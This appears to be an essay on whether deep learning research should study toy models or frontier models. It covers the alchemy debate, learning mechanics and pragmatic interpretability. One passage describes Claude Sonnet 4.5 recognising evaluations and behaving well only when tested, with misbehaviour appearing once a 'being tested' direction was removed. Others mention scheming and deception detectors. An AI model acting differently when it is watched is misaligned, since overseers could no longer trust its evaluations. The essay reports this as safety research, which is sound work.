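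### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a "test of time" award at the NIPS conference in December 2017. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, because its practitioners had methods that worked but could not explain why. A week later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), the two clarified that they wanted better experiments more than new theory. They thought experimental work had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked. They asked for simple theorems and for simple, controlled experiments like the ones physicists run.

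In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought that demanding theory had already done harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He compared this to looking under a street light for keys dropped somewhere else.

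In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that trial and error was important and saw the problem as one of teaching. Experts had built their intuition by running many experiments, while newcomers saw only entire models that somehow worked. Simple experiments would let experts pass on what they knew in small pieces.

The history LeCun cites is a good argument against waiting for a theory before using a method, but Rahimi and Recht had not asked anyone to wait. His street-light objection is more relevant to toy models, which researchers choose partly because they are easy to study. The objection applies whenever a researcher has no reason to expect the toy model's mechanism to appear in large networks.

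One of the talk's examples was batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to a layer using their average and spread over a batch of data. The usual explanation for its benefit was that it keeps the distribution of each layer's inputs stable while the earlier layers change. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) tested this by training a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with and without the method. Batch normalization consistently sped up training, but it made much less difference to how the layers' inputs shifted. This result cast doubt on the usual explanation, and the test needed only a network small enough to retrain at will.

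### A toy that anyone could check

Rahimi and Recht also presented a toy model of their own, a linear network with two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, that has to learn y = Ax. If the inputs are independent with variance one, the average loss is

L = ‖W₁W₂ − A‖²

which is the sum of the squared entries of W₁W₂ − A. Some choice of weights makes this zero. The difficulty is meant to come from A's condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which A stretches an input. A high ratio tends to make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, and gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest. If the curvature differs by a factor of 100,000, each step removes about a 100,000th of the error in the flattest direction, and 3,000 steps remove 3 percent.

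*Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum*, a code notebook, runs gradient descent and Adam for 3,000 steps at four learning rates each. The loss fell by a few orders of magnitude but never reached zero. The same thing happened with the exact average loss, so more data would not have helped. The notebook recommends the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which solves a least-squares problem at each step.

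Colleagues soon found weaknesses in the talk's examples. One thought the original condition number, 10²⁰, was too high, and Rahimi and Recht confirmed that 10⁵ gave similar behaviour. Another traced a separate example of unstable training to a software bug. A change in rounding had turned Adam's β₂ from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

The notebook's code also fails to make A as badly conditioned as intended. It builds A by multiplying the ten rows of a random matrix by evenly spaced factors, from 1 up to the chosen condition number. Only the first row stays small, and since A has just six columns, the other nine rows normally prevent it from being nearly flat in any direction. Its true condition number is usually below a few hundred, whether the setting is 10⁵ or 10²⁰, so bad conditioning may not be why gradient descent stalls. A researcher could find out by choosing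 A's singular values directly and varying only their ratio, which is easier than any comparable check on a frontier training run.

Even a correct toy model might not apply to networks in use. Rahimi and Recht point out that practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or Adam can train them, so an optimizer that lowers the training error faster can give worse test error. A toy model built from scratch has not gone through this selection, so gradient descent can fail on it and still work well on the architectures people have kept.

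### The learning mechanics programme

Simple experiments do not add up to a theory by themselves. Simon and colleagues believe that one is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. It would predict average quantities, such as the loss, from a mathematical description of training. They give five kinds of evidence for it:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified settings exactly, such as deep linear networks.
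2. Limits such as infinite width make large networks easier to describe.
3. Simple empirical laws hold for quantities such as the loss.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of many training settings from one another.
5. Different networks and datasets show some of the same behaviour.

Toy models provide most of the first kind of evidence. Simon and colleagues compare them to the hydrogen atom, which gave physicists intuitions about much larger systems. They also use LeCun's example of the steam engine, but emphasize that the thermodynamics developed afterwards explained far more than engines. LeCun and Simon's group therefore agree that theory usually comes after invention. Simon thinks the time for theory has come, and told Imbue, the AI company that funds his work, that large models were harder to study scientifically while the methods for training them were still unsettled.

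His best example of theory helping practice is μP, the rule for copying settings from narrow networks to wide ones. He compares it to testing a small model of a bridge. Making a bridge ten times larger in every dimension multiplies its weight by a thousand but the cross-section of its supports by only a hundred, so each square centimetre of support carries ten times the load. An engineer who knows this can correct for it instead of wrongly assuming that the large bridge will stand because the small one did.

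Critics of the programme object that theorists have tried for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks, and the regularities found in them, are recent. Critics also object that the systems theorists understand are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are already useful, and include μP and the power laws for loss among their examples. These two examples support small-scale experiments better than exactly solvable toys, because researchers discovered the power laws by measuring networks of many sizes, and Kosson and colleagues have questioned the original explanation of why μP works.

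A third objection is that people mostly care about a model's high-level behaviour. Simon and colleagues answer that we need to study networks at several levels, much as we study living things through physics, biology and psychology. That is reasonable, but they place learning mechanics at the level farthest from a model's goals and personality. A theory of the training process may eventually help to explain why a model deceives its users, but someone who needs to know this year whether it does will have to test the model.

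### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in late 2025, explains why they no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. They were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour they now cared about, such as that of agents that reason at length in complicated environments. They also wanted results within about ten years, and thought artificial general intelligence likely enough to arrive within two to five years that they favoured work that would be useful by then. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead.

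The team now starts with a goal that matters for safety and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first. The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8 percent of cases.

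This result is useful because the original tests had stopped measuring what they were meant to. The 8 percent figure is less certain. Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention has removed the model's awareness of being tested or merely had side effects. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help estimate how much misbehaviour comes from disturbing the model.

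Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as short lists of candidate features, did not beat the direction found from two prompts. The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on them. For months it measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing what accuracy would be good enough. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would handle unfamiliar data better, which they mostly did not. But the autoencoders did reveal things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person.

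These disappointing results are evidence against a method that grew out of a toy model, but they do not show that the toy model's explanation of superposition was wrong. Networks could pack features together as the toy model predicts, and those features could still be hard to separate.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important breakthroughs seldom come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would change, especially before he invented it. The reader is right that a ten-year limit would exclude some valuable science. However, people remember Newton because he succeeded, and his example doesn't show how many unplanned projects led nowhere. Google DeepMind still allows exploratory work, but with an "aggressive" two-week limit, after which the researchers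 look for a task that could validate their findings.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes judging interpretability by whether a chosen metric improves. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction but warns that the harder researchers optimize a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. Google DeepMind acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now". Such a detector would score perfectly on a poor benchmark but miss real deception.

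Google DeepMind accepts falsifiable predictions about a model as proxy tasks, as well as benchmarks. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should stop the refusals. This is close to the "signature" that Diaz-Rodriguez asks for. A toy model that yields such a prediction can therefore be part of a pragmatic project.

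Frontier models are stand-ins too, for future models. Google DeepMind wants methods that will work on those models, and describes Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best proxies available for them. Sonnet 4.5 probably has more in common with its successors than a two-layer network does, but the researchers still need reasons to think that later models will have similar internal representations of being tested.

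### Whether some behaviour needs scale

Researchers cannot study how models behave when they recognize a test by using a small model that is unable to recognize one. Google DeepMind lists other behaviour that earlier models did not show, including hints of scheming. Simon and colleagues add an example from theory, that networks trained on different data, and even on images and on text, seem to develop more similar internal representations as they get larger and better. This trend became visible only with recent models, and how strong it looks depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

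Even so, researchers can sometimes reproduce such behaviour in a more convenient model once they know about it. Google DeepMind describes work in which researchers fine-tuned openly available models on artificial documents to study the models' awareness of being tested. Researchers learned what to look for from the frontier model and used the altered models to vary the cause, though the usual cautions about model organisms apply.

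### Whether a smaller network is a simpler one

Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics fails in many small, handcrafted cases in exchange for a simple theory of realistic networks. A researcher who starts with such a case may be making the problem harder.

Averaging is one reason to believe this, as with the lattice gas. The random variation in an average of n independent neurons shrinks as 1/√n, so it is about 14 percent of a single neuron's variation with 50 neurons and 1 percent with 10,000. A very small network can therefore depend on its random initial weights in ways that a wide one does not.

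Many theorists regard practical networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Nobody has proved it or stated it precisely, but Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that cannot be had in any other way would refute it. If the hypothesis holds, the smallest networks are the poorest approximations, and researchers should simplify the data before they shrink the network.

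The argument does not rule out small toy models. Simon and colleagues themselves mention the view that a complete theory would have to include the solvable settings it grew from. That view is consistent with their other prediction if those settings are connected to realistic networks, for example by a limit. A puzzle built by hand may have no such connection. The argument also does not affect the use of toy models as counterexamples.

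### Cost, access and changing targets

The compute needed to train a language model grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If both are a thousand times smaller, training takes about a million times less compute. This matters for any question about what training does, because answering it takes many runs. It matters much less for questions about a finished model, such as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which needed access to the model's activations but no new training run.

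Only Anthropic could run that experiment on Sonnet 4.5, because outsiders do not have its weights. Outsiders can examine open-weight models, though these are usually less capable than the best closed models. An open-weight model is often good enough for testing whether a mechanism found in a toy model occurs in a large network. Studying how the mechanism formed also requires snapshots from training, and preferably the training data, which fewer developers release.

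Diaz-Rodriguez argues that reviewers make this inequality worse by treating size and complexity as signs of depth, so a good idea tested on a modest network may never be published. He recommends using the simplest model that still falls within the scope of the claim. This works only if researchers state that scope honestly, as Judah Folkman did after his drugs had cured cancer in laboratory mice, when he told a reporter only that he could probably cure a mouse.

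Frontier models also change quickly. Researchers who find a direction in one model's activations cannot simply reuse it in the model's successor, although their method of finding it may still work. Toy models stay the same, so different groups can keep building on each other's findings about modular addition. But toy results can become outdated when training practice changes, for instance when developers replace Adam with Muon.

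Small networks have been most useful for questions about training. Developers have used them to find settings to copy to larger runs, and Wortsman and colleagues used them to predict that a model with 4.8 billion weights would diverge. Research on frontier models has been better at finding out what a particular system does, usually without fully explaining how it came to do it.

### A decision guide

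The choice depends mainly on whether answering the question requires training a network again.

| Question | What to study first | When to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Can any network of this kind do this? | A toy model | One verified case settles it, and the next question is how often it happens in practice |
| What causes this effect during training? | A toy model, retrained with one cause changed at a time | The toy yields a prediction that its rivals do not share, which is ready for a larger network |
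| Which settings will work in a large run? | Networks of several sizes | The best setting drifts with size, or a new instability appears |
| Does this particular model misbehave? | That model | It does, and rival explanations fit equally well, so someone has to vary the training of a smaller model |
| Does this method find hidden faults? | A model organism with a known fault | It works there, so a frontier model is the next test |
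| Why does a large model do something that small ones do not? | The large model | Someone reproduces the behaviour in a model that is cheap to retrain |
| How will the next generation behave? | The most capable model available and a series of smaller ones | The trend across sizes breaks, and a toy may help to explain why |

Questions about mechanisms usually require alternating between toy and frontier models. Diaz-Rodriguez illustrates this with a case that begins with a linear classifier with weights w. Each training example has an input x and a label y of +1 or −1. Its margin is y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right. If the loss is the sum of e^(−margin) over all examples, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient once every answer is right. An example with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the loss as one with a margin of 10. Theorists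 proved that the direction of w therefore approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, and they extended the result to some deep networks.

This predicts that in larger networks the smallest margin, divided by a measure of the size of the weights, will keep growing after training error reaches zero. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li observed this growth in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. A language model never meets the condition of the proof, because it never predicts every token correctly. The next step is therefore to make some of the toy model's examples impossible to classify and work out what the theory predicts then.

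When an effect predicted from a toy model does not appear in a large network, the researcher should not always go back to the toy, because the large experiment may have been too insensitive, as Allen-Zhu argued about multi-step lookup. Before running the large experiment, the researcher should estimate the size of the effect and check that the experiment could detect it. If it could and the effect is still absent, the toy lacks something that matters in the large network, and bridging experiments can help identify what. If no feasible experiment could detect the effect, the researcher should limit any claims to networks like the toy.
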